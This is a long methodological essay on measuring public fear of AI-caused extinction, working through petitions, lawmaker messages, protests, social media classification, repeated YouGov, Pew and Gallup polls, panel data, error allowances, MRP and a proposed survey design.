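Signatures from a small, identifiable group are easier to check. In the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies voiced concern that AI is developing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Outsiders can look up the named signatories but have to trust the organisers about the rest.

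Only a tiny fraction of the people who would agree with a petition sign it. In a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, *AI Principles* (2026), 69% agreed with a call to prohibit superintelligence that was nearly identical to the petition's, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed (figures are rounded). If the United States has about 150 million likely voters, that is roughly 770 people who agree for each of the petition's 134,015 signatures, even if every signer was American. The tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflated the 69%, but halving it would still leave more than 380 people for each signature.

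### Messages to lawmakers and marches

ControlAI (2026) reported that between December 2024 and January 2026 more than 30,000 people used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers about the risk of extinction. That is about five messages per person, so a reader who saw only the number of messages could overestimate the number of people fivefold.

ControlAI has since reported a total of more than 195,000 messages, without saying how many people sent them. The number of senders could be anywhere from about 30,000, if the earlier senders sent all of the extra 35,000 messages, to about 65,000, if each extra message came from someone new. Both figures depend on ControlAI's own records.

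Estimating the number of people behind a total requires the average per person, which is hard to guess when a few people contribute far more than the rest. Readers answering a question by EdoArad tried to estimate how many people gave to GiveWell, the charity evaluator, which had received $42 million in a year from donors who each gave up to $1 million. One reader guessed an average gift of $5,000, which implied 8,400 donors, then tried the $750 median from a survey of effective altruists, which implied 56,000. EdoArad pointed out that the calculation needs the mean, which was $9,761 in that survey and implies only about 4,300 donors. Even this figure is unreliable, because the survey's mean covered gifts to all charities and its respondents probably give more than other donors.

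Contacting a legislator can take very little effort. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* gives callers a script, with content from ControlAI, for asking their representative to support a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. A caller may care more about hacking than about extinction. Team Human sends each signature to the signer's representative, and Resistbot sends its petition to the Senate, so one click could count toward both signature and message totals.

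Joining a march takes more effort, but observers give different attendance figures. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put PauseAI's London rally of 21 November 2026 at about 1,000 people, while Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) reported hundreds. The figures may differ partly because people join and leave a march along the way. Either figure is large compared with the group's earlier protests. Two people came to the first PauseAI UK protest in 2023, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that, a year before it was written, the largest protest so far had drawn fewer than 50.

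Organisers' stated aims help show who might attend a march. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a London march on 5 December, cited misinformation, surveillance and data centres and did not mention extinction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for 20 October in the United States, quoted a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone, but its partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups. Counting everyone at such events as fearing AI doom would wrongly include many people who don't.

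### Posts on social media

Social media posts are easier to collect in bulk than membership figures or signatures, but it is harder to estimate from them how many people are concerned. In a 2019 study of US adults on Twitter (now X), the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% of users wrote 80% of the tweets, and that the median user posted only twice a month. The platform has changed a lot since, but posting is usually this unequal on large sites.

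Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users write 80% of the posts, and half of those 100 fear AI doom, compared with 5% of the other 900. People who fear it then write 41% of the posts but make up only 9.5% of the users. Counting accounts instead of posts removes this error, but it still misses people who read about AI doom every day and never post. Their views may differ from those of people who do.

Automated accounts inflate the number of posts, and they could make the public look either more or less frightened, depending on what their owners want to promote. In 2017 the computer scientist Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were automated. Language models have since made such accounts more convincing, so software that looks for clumsy repetition will miss more of them.

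Platforms also choose which posts to show, and usually favour ones that provoke a reaction. A researcher who collects the top search results for "AI extinction" will probably get more alarm and more mockery than a random sample would contain. A change to the ranking software can also double view counts when nobody has changed their mind.

Finally, a platform's users are not a representative sample of the public. The American Twitter users in Pew's study had a median age of 40, compared with 47 for all US adults, and 42% had a university degree, compared with 31% of all adults. Weighting could correct those two differences, but most accounts don't list the user's age or education.

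### Classifying posts

To measure how many posts express fear of AI doom, researchers usually start by collecting posts with search terms. A search for "AI" and "doom" will return posts about AI playing the video game *Doom* and miss a post that says machines will kill us all by 2030. The researchers then define what counts as fear of AI doom, for example that the writer must appear to believe AI could cause human extinction. Two people independently label a sample, and if they often disagree, the definition needs revising. After that, a language model or other classifier can label the rest.

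Irony is hard for a classifier because the author doesn't mean the words literally. "Can't wait to be turned into paperclips" could come from a frightened person making a dark joke or from someone mocking frightened people, and the author's other posts may be the only clue. Quotation causes similar errors. Many people who quote a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction are ridiculing it or just passing on the news, but a classifier given only the post may label them all as fearful.

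Researchers can correct the total by checking random subsets by hand. In an invented example, a classifier labels 20,000 of 100,000 posts as fearful. The researchers read 500 posts chosen at random from those 20,000 and 500 from the other 80,000. They find that 60% of the first group and 3% of the second really express fear:

labelled fearful: 20,000 × 0.60 = 12,000

labelled not fearful: 80,000 × 0.03 = 2,400

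corrected total: 14,400

The corrected share is 14.4%, down from 20%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group of 80,000 posts, where 500 were read by hand and each error found stands for 160 posts. Reading 1,500 of them instead would cut the margin to about 1.1 points.

The posts checked by hand must be a random sample, because a classifier may be much more or less accurate on popular posts than on obscure ones. Error rates can also shift after a big news story, when more people quote the same headline. Hand-checking cannot recover posts that the search missed, and if the checkers misunderstand a joke, the corrected total will include their mistake.

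### What the counts can establish

Online counts can measure groups that are too small to show up in a poll. The 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools are about 0.01% of American and British adults, so a poll of 2,000 people would probably include none of them. If ControlAI's records are accurate, at least 30,000 people in the two countries have acted on a concern about extinction, however briefly. The full number would also include people who wrote to a politician without the tools.

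Combining several lists also gives a range, because the same person may be on more than one. The higher count for the superintelligence statement is 134,015 signatures. If each came from a different person, the signers and ControlAI's 30,000 message senders add up to between 134,015 people (if every sender also signed) and about 164,000 (if none did).

A running count can reveal a sudden change within days. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in a few days, after stories about rogue AI agents and warnings from researchers. The local newspaper gave no exact figure and did not explain what signing up involved. An increase that large is unlikely to be noise, but it did not measure how many people would turn out to protest. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*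 (Torrez, 2026) reported on 17 September that about two dozen people had protested outside the technology conference. If at least 20,000 people had signed up in Britain, the 1,000 or so at the November rally were equal to at most 5% of that number.

The total number of signatures almost never falls, even when signers change their minds, so the number of new signatures per week is more informative. A drop in the weekly number doesn't necessarily mean that concern is fading, because most people who follow such campaigns may have already signed.

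Membership and signature lists can also supply the overlaps that capture-recapture needs. Organisations can use software to count the email addresses their lists have in common without revealing the addresses to each other. A petition and a mailing list that advertise each other would be a poor pair, because they would share too many names.

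## Measuring change over time

A pollster who can't say how many people fear AI doom may still be able to say whether the number is rising. If a question's wording makes concern look 15 points higher than it is, and true concern goes from 30% to 40%, the polls will show 45% and then 55%. Both levels are wrong, but the ten-point rise is right. With T for the true share and *b* for the bias in each poll:

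measured change = (T₂ + b₂) − (T₁ + b₁) = (T₂ − T₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

Comparing two polls removes a bias only if it is the same in both. Errors that depend on the size of the group being measured don't cancel completely. If a question has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a true rise of ten points appears as a rise of seven (10 × (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 7).

### What has to stay the same

To keep the bias constant, a pollster has to repeat the wording, the answer options, the preceding questions, the source of respondents and the weighting. Few have done this for AI. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only a single point in time.

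YouGov comes closest to tracking concern about extinction over time. Since April 2023 it has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result, from a survey of three questions. In the latest poll with a published total, YouGov (2026) put the same question last of 30 published questions, right after one about trusting AI with decisions on deadly force. This placement could have raised or lowered the concern people reported.

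YouGov's party weighting has changed too. The targets were 33% Democrats and 28% Republicans in its second poll of April 2023, and 31% and 33% in 2026. This probably matters little, because if the parties differ by nine points, as they did when YouGov asked about technology in general, the new targets lower the total by about a third of a point.

Polls from 2025 onwards are easier to compare. The March 2025 questionnaire (YouGov, 2025) opened with the same question about feelings towards AI as the April 2026 one, and YouGov weighted both polls similarly.

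### Concern about the end of the human race

Concern fell after April 2023 to a low of 36%, in a poll reported by the marketing website MarketingProfs, and then recovered. The last column of the table shows how large a change from the previous poll must be to exceed its margin of error.

| YouGov poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
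| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | | |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | 0 | 4.1 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | −3 | 4.9 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | −4 | 4.7 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −3 | 5.2 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | +1 | 5.1 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | +6 | 5.2 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | +2 | 5.3 |

The margins come from the earlier formula for comparing two polls, with the design effect D added:

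margin on the change = 1.96 × √( D × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

In April 2026 the weights averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.809, so D was 1 + 0.809², or about 1.65. The table assumes the same value throughout. For the rise from 37% to 43% that YouGov (2025) reported between March and June 2025, the part in square brackets is 0.2331/1,132 + 0.2451/1,112, or 0.000426. Multiplying this by 1.65 and taking the square root gives 0.0265, which multiplied by 1.96 is 5.2 points.

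The six-point rise therefore barely passes the test. Because YouGov rounds its percentages, the unrounded change could have been as small as five points, which would fail. The rise is also the only one of seven changes in the table to pass, and seven tests would produce at least one false alarm roughly 30% of the time even if nothing had changed.

Combining polls gives a firmer answer. The two polls from December 2024 and March 2025 average 36.5%, and the two from June 2025 and April 2026 average 44%. The difference is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 also easily exceeds its margin, although no change from one poll to the next does.

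YouGov's other questions help rule out that its panel had become more anxious about AI in general. The share of workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. If more anxious people had joined the panel, that share should have risen too.

In a YouGov poll published in September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. If liberals make up 30% of adults, their rise alone would add nearly six points to the national figure. But the national figure in April 2026 was no higher than in April 2023 and only two points higher than in November 2023. Either much of the rise among liberals came after April 2026, or concern had fallen among moderates.

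### Broader questions about AI

More general measures of concern have followed a different path. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew draws its samples from its probability panel, and the latest had 3,488 respondents, so its figures are less affected by chance and by changes in who volunteers.

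Pew's figure stayed flat while YouGov's fell by ten points and recovered. One reason is that Pew's question offers only three answers: more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023, perhaps because of jobs or privacy, has no stronger answer to choose. If nine in every 100 adults are in that position and start to fear extinction as well, YouGov's figure rises by nine points and Pew's does not change.

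A general measure of concern about AI can also rise before concern about extinction does. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 40% between December 2024 and March 2025, while concern about extinction rose by one point. Both then rose together, and the share expecting a negative effect reached 47% in June.

Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% thought it did more harm in 2026, up from 31% in 2025. Concern in YouGov's series has also risen recently, but the age pattern differs between the two questions. In 2023, adults under 30 were less likely than the public as a whole to see net harm (30% against 40%). In YouGov's poll of 7–11 April that year, adults under 30 were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned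 about extinction (60% against 30%).

Quinnipiac has also repeated a question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this "an 11% increase" since April 2025. That almost certainly means 11 percentage points, from 44%, since an 11% increase would have started from about 50%.

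### Comparisons that mislead

Combining results from different pollsters into one series can show a trend that doesn't exist. YouGov found 45% concerned in April 2026 and the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% in September, but most of that 28-point gap could come from Quinnipiac's looser wording and different way of reaching people.

Polls from a single company can mislead in the same way. YouGov's 41% from early 2026 came from a question about "a technology", not AI, so it doesn't show a dip between the 43% before it and the 45% after it. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence. Comparing this with April's 45% would misleadingly suggest that fear had halved in two months. The same poll found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 71% for a similar question three weeks earlier.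 That 6-point difference is larger than the margin of error on the change, which would be about 4.3 points with 1,500 people in each poll, so the rewording may have had a real effect.

The choice of starting date can make a flat series look like a rising one. YouGov's question shows a nine-point rise since December 2024 but a one-point fall since April 2023. Gallup's shows an eight-point rise since 2025 but a one-point fall since 2023, and Pew's shows a 15-point rise since 2021 but no rise since 2023. Starting from the lowest point in a series also exaggerates the change, because that poll is more likely than the others to have come out low by chance. Publishing every reading avoids the problem.

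Differences between groups in one poll are a poor guide to how concern will change. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Concern fell over the next 20 months, although an analyst might have predicted from this gap that it would grow as more people took up AI.

Changes within subgroups should be interpreted with the most caution. If YouGov had interviewed 300 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change in their concern would be about ten points, and with 100 in each it would be 17.5. The 19-point rise among liberals exceeds both margins. The apparent stability among conservatives is less certain, because with 300 conservatives in each poll, the results would be consistent with a real rise of up to nine points or a fall of up to 11.

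In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who said AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest increase in any age group. When several changes are measured with noise, the largest is usually an overestimate. But the share had also risen the year before, from 27%, and other Gallup research on young adults is consistent with a rise, so the increase is probably real, though it may be smaller than 11 points.

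Pollsters sometimes redefine a subgroup between reports. In May 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 52% of Independents expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States. When it published the same survey again in August, it used a different party measure and also counted people who had given no party as Independents. The group grew from 115 people to 162, and the share expecting a negative effect fell to 42%. The summer survey put that share at 46%, which is six points below the figure published in May but four points above the revised figure. With groups this small, the margin of error on the change is about 14 points, so neither difference is good evidence that opinion changed.

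### The news of September 2026

Several polls, including the one for Politico that The Express Tribune reported, came soon after the warnings about AI that September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* covered British opinion after a week of such warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a US poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

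Pollsters asked these questions while the news was still fresh, but Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% can't show how much the warnings changed opinion because there are no earlier answers to the same questions. YouGov's 61% among liberals can be compared with a reading from 2023, but the rise could have come at any point between the two polls.

The first YouGov poll in 2023 came days after technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Concern was 46% then and 36% about 20 months later. Part of the 46% may have been a temporary reaction to the letter, but only a poll from before the letter could show how much. The September 2026 figures could also fall as a reaction fades.

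No pollster appears to have published a new national figure for concern about extinction since the end of that month, so it is unknown whether the level has changed. On 5 November, YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) repeated its broader question, which 46% had answered negatively in April. Answers to that question can't show whether concern about extinction has changed, because in early 2025 they shifted while concern about extinction hardly did.

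A pollster could find out by repeating the September questions after several quiet months. If news breaks while a poll is under way, the pollster can also compare people interviewed before and after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviews each wave in two batches. In summer 2026 it questioned 652 people between 16 and 28 June and 668 between 7 and 19 July. Each batch has a margin of error of about five points, so an event between them would have to shift opinion by about seven points to stand out from sampling error.

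### Interviewing the same people again

Most of these series use a new sample each time, whereas a panel study surveys the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. It calculated the change in two ways, by treating the waves as separate samples and by averaging the changes in each person's answers.

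| Answer | Change between waves (95% interval) | Average change within persons (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

The intervals in the last column are narrower because people who oppose data centres in March tend to oppose them in June, and comparing each person with themselves removes the differences between people. If both waves have the same standard error and *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers, then:

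standard error of the change = standard error of one wave × √( 2(1 − r) )

With separate samples *r* is zero. For data centres, the narrower interval is worth as much as nearly doubling the size of both samples.

A panel also shows individual changes that cancel out in the totals, which two separate polls would miss. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, but the width of the within-person interval implies that roughly a quarter of the panel switched into or out of that answer. About 13% switched to it and 14% switched away from it.

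Some of those people had changed their minds, and others probably had no settled view. A third wave could help tell them apart. The correlation between the two waves on this question, using the full range of answers, was 0.64. If views are stable and people just answer inconsistently, the correlation between the first and third waves should also be about 0.64. If people answer accurately and their views drift at a steady rate, it should fall to about 0.41 (0.64 squared).

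The Annenberg surveys did not ask about extinction. A panel survey that did could explain the rise among liberals. Liberals may have become more afraid, or some people who already feared AI may have started to call themselves liberal. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with separate polls, but with a panel they can classify each person by the group they chose at the start.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly can change their opinions, since someone who answered questions about AI in the first wave may pay more attention to AI news afterwards. A pollster can measure this effect by asking a new sample the same questions during the second wave and comparing its answers with the panel's.

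## Combining the evidence into an estimate

To convert percentages into numbers of people, we can use the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population*, which gives 269,763,509 US residents aged 18 or over on 1 July 2025. One percentage point is therefore about 2.7 million people. The population figure is much more certain than the percentages. If it were 1% too low, a count of 73 million fearful adults would be short by less than a million.

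In the estimates below, a measured number comes from asking Americans the relevant question in 2025 or 2026, a borrowed number comes from another country, year or question, and an assumed number is a judgement.

### People who call extinction likely

The measured figure, reported by Jain, is 27% of registered voters in The Argument's poll. In a national sample of adults from May 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found that 78% said they were registered at their present address, so the 27% describes only about that share of adults. Applying it to every adult would give 73 million people, but that assumes the roughly 59 million unregistered adults hold the same opinions as registered voters.

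There is some evidence that unregistered adults answer differently. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years, such as developing weapons or blackmailing users. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, as did 66% of 1,700 registered voters. Assuming the voters were among the 2,000 adults, the share among the other 300 was:

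(0.63 × 2,000 − 0.66 × 1,700) / 300 = 46%

The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be between 40% and 52%. Also, about 31% of unregistered adults were unsure, compared with 18% of voters.

That 20-point gap is borrowed from a question about misuse, and the gap on extinction might run the other way. A cautious assumption is that the unregistered share who call extinction likely is within 20 points of the voters' 27% in either direction:

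low: 0.78 × 27% + 0.22 × 7% = 22.6%

high: 0.78 × 27% + 0.22 × 47% = 31.4%

Moving from voters to all adults therefore adds an uncertainty of 4.4 points either side of 27%.

### Adding other errors to the sampling error

Pollsters publish a margin for sampling error because they can calculate it. An analyst has to choose an allowance for the other errors and explain the choice.

| Source of error | Allowance | Where it comes from |
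|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2.1 points | Calculated for 3,008 respondents, with an assumed design effect of 1.7 |
| Unregistered adults | 4.4 points | Measured registration rate, borrowed gap, assumed direction |
| Sample quality | 5.5 points | Borrowed from Pew's 2024 opt-in sample, in which 7% said yes to most questions. Removing that many automatic "likely" answers would lower 27% to 21.5% |
| Wording | 10 points | Assumed, because polls with nearly identical questions about AI policy have differed by 8 and 15 points |

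If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out, so the analyst squares the allowances, adds them and takes the square root:

√(2.1² + 4.4² + 5.5² + 10²) = 12.4 points

Combining the evidence gives an estimate that about 15% to 39% of US adults, or 40 to 105 million people, fear AI doom. The range would be 25% to 29% if it accounted only for sampling error.

Doubt about wording is the largest allowance, so it has the most influence on the combined margin. Removing it would reduce the margin to 7.3 points, while eliminating sampling error would only reduce it to 12.2. Paying for a wording experiment would therefore improve this estimate far more than paying for more respondents.

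The 12.4-point margin assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. Careless respondents, for example, may be common on a panel and also especially easy for a loaded question to sway. If every error pushed the same way, the allowances would add up to 22 points, and the range would be 5% to 49%. The margin is also less exact than one calculated from a random sample, because it depends on judgments about the size of each error. Allowing only 5 points for wording would reduce it to 8.9 points.

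The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov survey that SmarterArticles cited is above the range. That survey asked whether AI would "destroy humanity" and offered no "not sure" option, which probably explains some of the gap. No experiment has tested this, so for anyone who thinks the two questions mean the same thing, the top of the range should be at least 53%.

### Why averaging the polls doesn't help

Averaging the polls does not settle such disagreements. The mean of 73%, 63%, 53% and 27% is 54%, but that figure mostly reflects which questions pollsters chose to ask. It is not the share of people who are concerned, who see a moderate risk or who think extinction likely. Adding Gallup's 1% for people who name technology as the country's most important problem would lower the average to 43% without anyone changing their mind. Giving larger polls more weight would not fix this problem.

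Pooling is legitimate when several samples measure the same thing. The questions and answer options should match, as should the population and the method of recruitment, and the dates should be close enough that opinion is unlikely to have moved. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey meets these conditions, because its two batches of interviews were parts of one design. The batches had margins of 4.97 and 4.88 points, and the margin for both together is:

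1 / √(1/4.97² + 1/4.88²) = 3.48 points

This matches the margin the center published for the full sample. If two batches differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst should find out why before combining them. Pooling also doesn't remove any bias the batches share.

### The other groups

In April 2026, YouGov found that 45% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. Timing probably doesn't explain the whole 28-point gap, because YouGov's September poll found concern among only 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. If moderates fell in between, YouGov's national figure was at most 61%, at least 12 points below Quinnipiac's.

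Combining each poll's sampling error with the 5.5-point allowance for sample quality gives a range of 38% to 80%. Quinnipiac's telephone poll gets the same allowance because, although it avoids most of the careless answers found on opt-in panels, few people answer such calls. We add no allowance for question wording because the two questions already differ widely in wording, so adding one would count the same uncertainty twice.

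One sense of "unprompted" concern is naming AI as a likely cause of extinction, which 9% of British adults did in 2024 and 34% of a small American sample did in 2026. The British figure needs a range wider than its margin of error because it is two years old and comes from another country. Subtracting four points, the gap between the American and Dutch figures in the Existential Risk Observatory's first surveys, gives a low end of 5%. The low end is not reduced further for the survey's age because the American figures have risen since 2023. Allowing for sampling error in the small American sample gives a high end of about 40%. This range is too wide to be of much use, but no published evidence justifies a narrower one.

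The other meaning is naming AI as a problem facing the country. In both August and September 2026, 1% of respondents gave answers in Gallup's nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology". The two polls can be pooled because Gallup used the same question and method in both. For its July poll, Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults and reported a four-point margin of error (Gallup, 2026), which implies a design effect of about 2. If the later polls were similar, the pooled range is about 0.1% to 2.2%, allowing for rounding.

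Gallup records more than one answer per person, so the category includes people who mentioned technology second. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) provides a rough check on the figure. In June, the pollsters asked voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. AI had no separate category, and all the answers under "Other" came to 6%. Unless the pollsters filed answers about AI under "Economy" or "Social", at most about 6% of voters named it.

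The Argument's figures imply that about 2% of voters both expect extinction and rank AI among their top two issues. Allowing for rounding gives a range of 1% to 3%, and sampling error widens it to between 0.5% and 3.8%. If the rate among unregistered adults is anywhere from zero to double the voters' rate, the range for all adults is 0.4% to 4.6%.

False positives could account for the entire low end of the estimate. Someone choosing their top two issues at random from a list of 15 would include AI 13% of the time, and might call extinction likely half the time. If 7% of the sample answered at random, they would add about 0.5 percentage points to the estimate. The list length and the 7% are both assumptions.

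| Group | Measured | Borrowed or assumed | Share of US adults | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned when asked | 45% and 73% | Allowance for sample quality | 38–80% | 103–216 million |
| Call extinction likely | 27% of voters; 78% of adults registered | Views of unregistered adults; allowances for sample quality and wording | 15–39% | 40–105 million |
| Name AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | 34% of a small US sample | British figure from 2024; gap between countries | 5–40% | 13–108 million |
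| Name technology, unprompted, as the country's most important problem | 1% | Size and design effect of the later polls | 0.1–2.2% | 0.3–5.9 million |
| Expect extinction and rank AI in their top two issues | About 2% of voters | Rate among unregistered adults; rate of random clicking | 0–5% | Up to 13 million |

These are rough ranges, and the table's rows overlap, so adding them together would count many people more than once.

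### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is a more systematic way to apply a sample's answers to a population. It models opinion in each demographic group, then weights the groups by their true size. It is most useful when a survey has very few respondents from some groups. Wyoming has 461,419 adults, for instance, so a national poll of 3,008 people would include about five of them.

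In the regression step, the analyst predicts each person's answer from characteristics such as age, education and state. "Multilevel" means that the model pulls the estimate for a small group toward the average for similar groups. A simplified version is:

group estimate = w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = n / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of respondents in the group, and *k* is larger when groups tend to resemble each other. Suppose *k* is 40 and the overall average is 27%. If a group has ten respondents and six of them call extinction likely, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 33.6%, compared with the raw 60%. If the group has 400 respondents and the same raw result, *w* is 0.91 and the estimate is 57%.

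In the poststratification step, the analyst multiplies each group's estimate by the number of adults in that group, using census data, and divides the sum by the total population:

population estimate = Σ (Nⱼ × θⱼ) / Σ Nⱼ

Nⱼ is the number of adults in group *j*, and θⱼ is the estimated share of them who hold the view. There may be thousands of groups, because each is usually narrow, such as women in Texas aged 30 to 44 with a degree.

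MRP could improve the estimates above if The Argument or Yahoo/YouGov released individual answers. It would correct for having too few people from one age group or state, and could give rough figures for each state. It can't correct for misunderstood questions or made-up answers. It also assumes that, within each narrow group, people who take surveys have the same opinions as people who don't. If Texan women with degrees who join survey panels are more worried about AI than those who never would, and the same is true in other groups, every group estimate could be too high, and weighting the estimates by accurate census counts would preserve the error. MRP also can't estimate the views of unregistered adults from a poll of voters, unless the analyst assumes that registered and unregistered people of the same age, education and so on have the same views.

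### Designing a better survey

A single survey could replace several of the assumptions above with measurements. In the design below, a pollster recruits 2,000 adults from a probability panel and tells them only that the survey is about current issues. Interviews with a probability panel usually cost much more than opt-in ones, but they remove most of the doubt about bogus respondents. Pollsters can also reuse some existing questions. Dreksler and colleagues describe a database of about 1,800 questions on AI from 218 studies, and recommend more use of validated measures. The times in the table are assumptions.

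| Order | What the pollster asks | Cost | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free recall | The country's biggest problems, then the likeliest causes of human extinction | Two minutes each, and staff time to code thousands of answers | Whether people think of AI before anyone names it |
| 2. Issue importance | Rank the top five of 15 issues, including AI | One minute | Whether AI is just outside people's top two or nowhere near |
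| 3. Likelihood | Rate several threats, including AI and an impossible one, with a "don't know" option | Two minutes | How many people are undecided or answering carelessly |
| 4. Probability | The chance of extinction by AI, as a percentage or "1 in X", with or without examples | One minute, and only 500 people per format | How much the format changes the number |
| 5. Actions | Donations, letters or protests about AI, with dates and recipients | Two minutes, and staff time to check records | Whether people have acted on the concern |
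| 6. Follow-up | What 400 randomly chosen people meant by their answers | Three minutes each, and skilled coders | Whether "likely" means "probable" or "possible" |
| 7. Second interview | The main questions again, about four weeks later | Nearly as much as the first interview | Whether people have settled opinions |

The order keeps later questions from influencing earlier answers. Once respondents have seen AI on a list, the pollster can no longer find out whether they would have thought of it themselves. The question about causes of extinction could still make people rank AI higher in the next step, so a random half should skip it. Comparing the two halves would show the size of that effect, but only 1,000 people would answer the free-recall question about extinction.

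Adding a question about an impossible threat, such as the Moon hitting the Earth within 50 years, would lengthen the survey by only a few seconds. If 6% say this is likely and 27% say extinction from AI is likely, correcting for false positives lowers the AI figure to about 22%, assuming everyone who expects extinction says so. But people who exaggerate may be more likely to do so about plausible threats, in which case the corrected figure would still be too high.

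In the likelihood step, the pollster could test wording without adding interview time by asking half the sample about "human extinction" and the other half about AI "destroying humanity". With 1,000 people per version and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.5 points, small enough to show whether wording explains even a quarter of the 26-point gap between The Argument's result and Yahoo/YouGov's. The pollster could then replace the assumed 10-point allowance with a measured one, but testing other changes at the same time, such as a time limit, would leave fewer people per version.

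Follow-up questions can also show why people gave an answer. The Express Tribune reports that Public First, polling for Politico, asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Comparing the two groups' views of the risk would indicate how much concern depends on trust in the people giving the warnings.

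Checking actions is the hardest part to do well, because the pollster needs people's permission to match their names with donation records. Asking at the start would put people off, so it's better to ask at the end, when the pollster already has the other answers of anyone who refuses. The people who agree may be unusual, so the pollster should compare their earlier answers with everyone else's.

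The second interview is the most expensive addition and probably the most valuable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 93% of its spring respondents in summer. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.55 for support for local data centres and 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI. Opinions about extinction could be even less stable. The two interviews were about four months apart, long enough for some people to change their minds, so a gap of about four weeks would be a better test of whether the first answer was improvised.

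A pollster with the budget for 4,000 interviews would do better to interview 2,000 people twice than 4,000 people once. Halving the sample would raise the maximum sampling margin from about 2 points to 2.9, an increase that matters little when the combined uncertainty is 12 points.

### Checking a published claim

Readers can check most poll reports by asking a few questions, applied here to the Common Dreams headline "Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity".

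1. What did the pollster ask? The question was about how large the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. It did not ask whether people were afraid.
2. Which answers make up the number? The 63% includes people who called the risk only "moderate". Without them it would be 37%.
3. Who answered, and how did the pollster find them? Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online. "Americans" is therefore fair, provided the sample resembled the adult population.
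4. When did they answer? They took the survey on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of widely reported warnings, so the result may be higher than in a quieter month.
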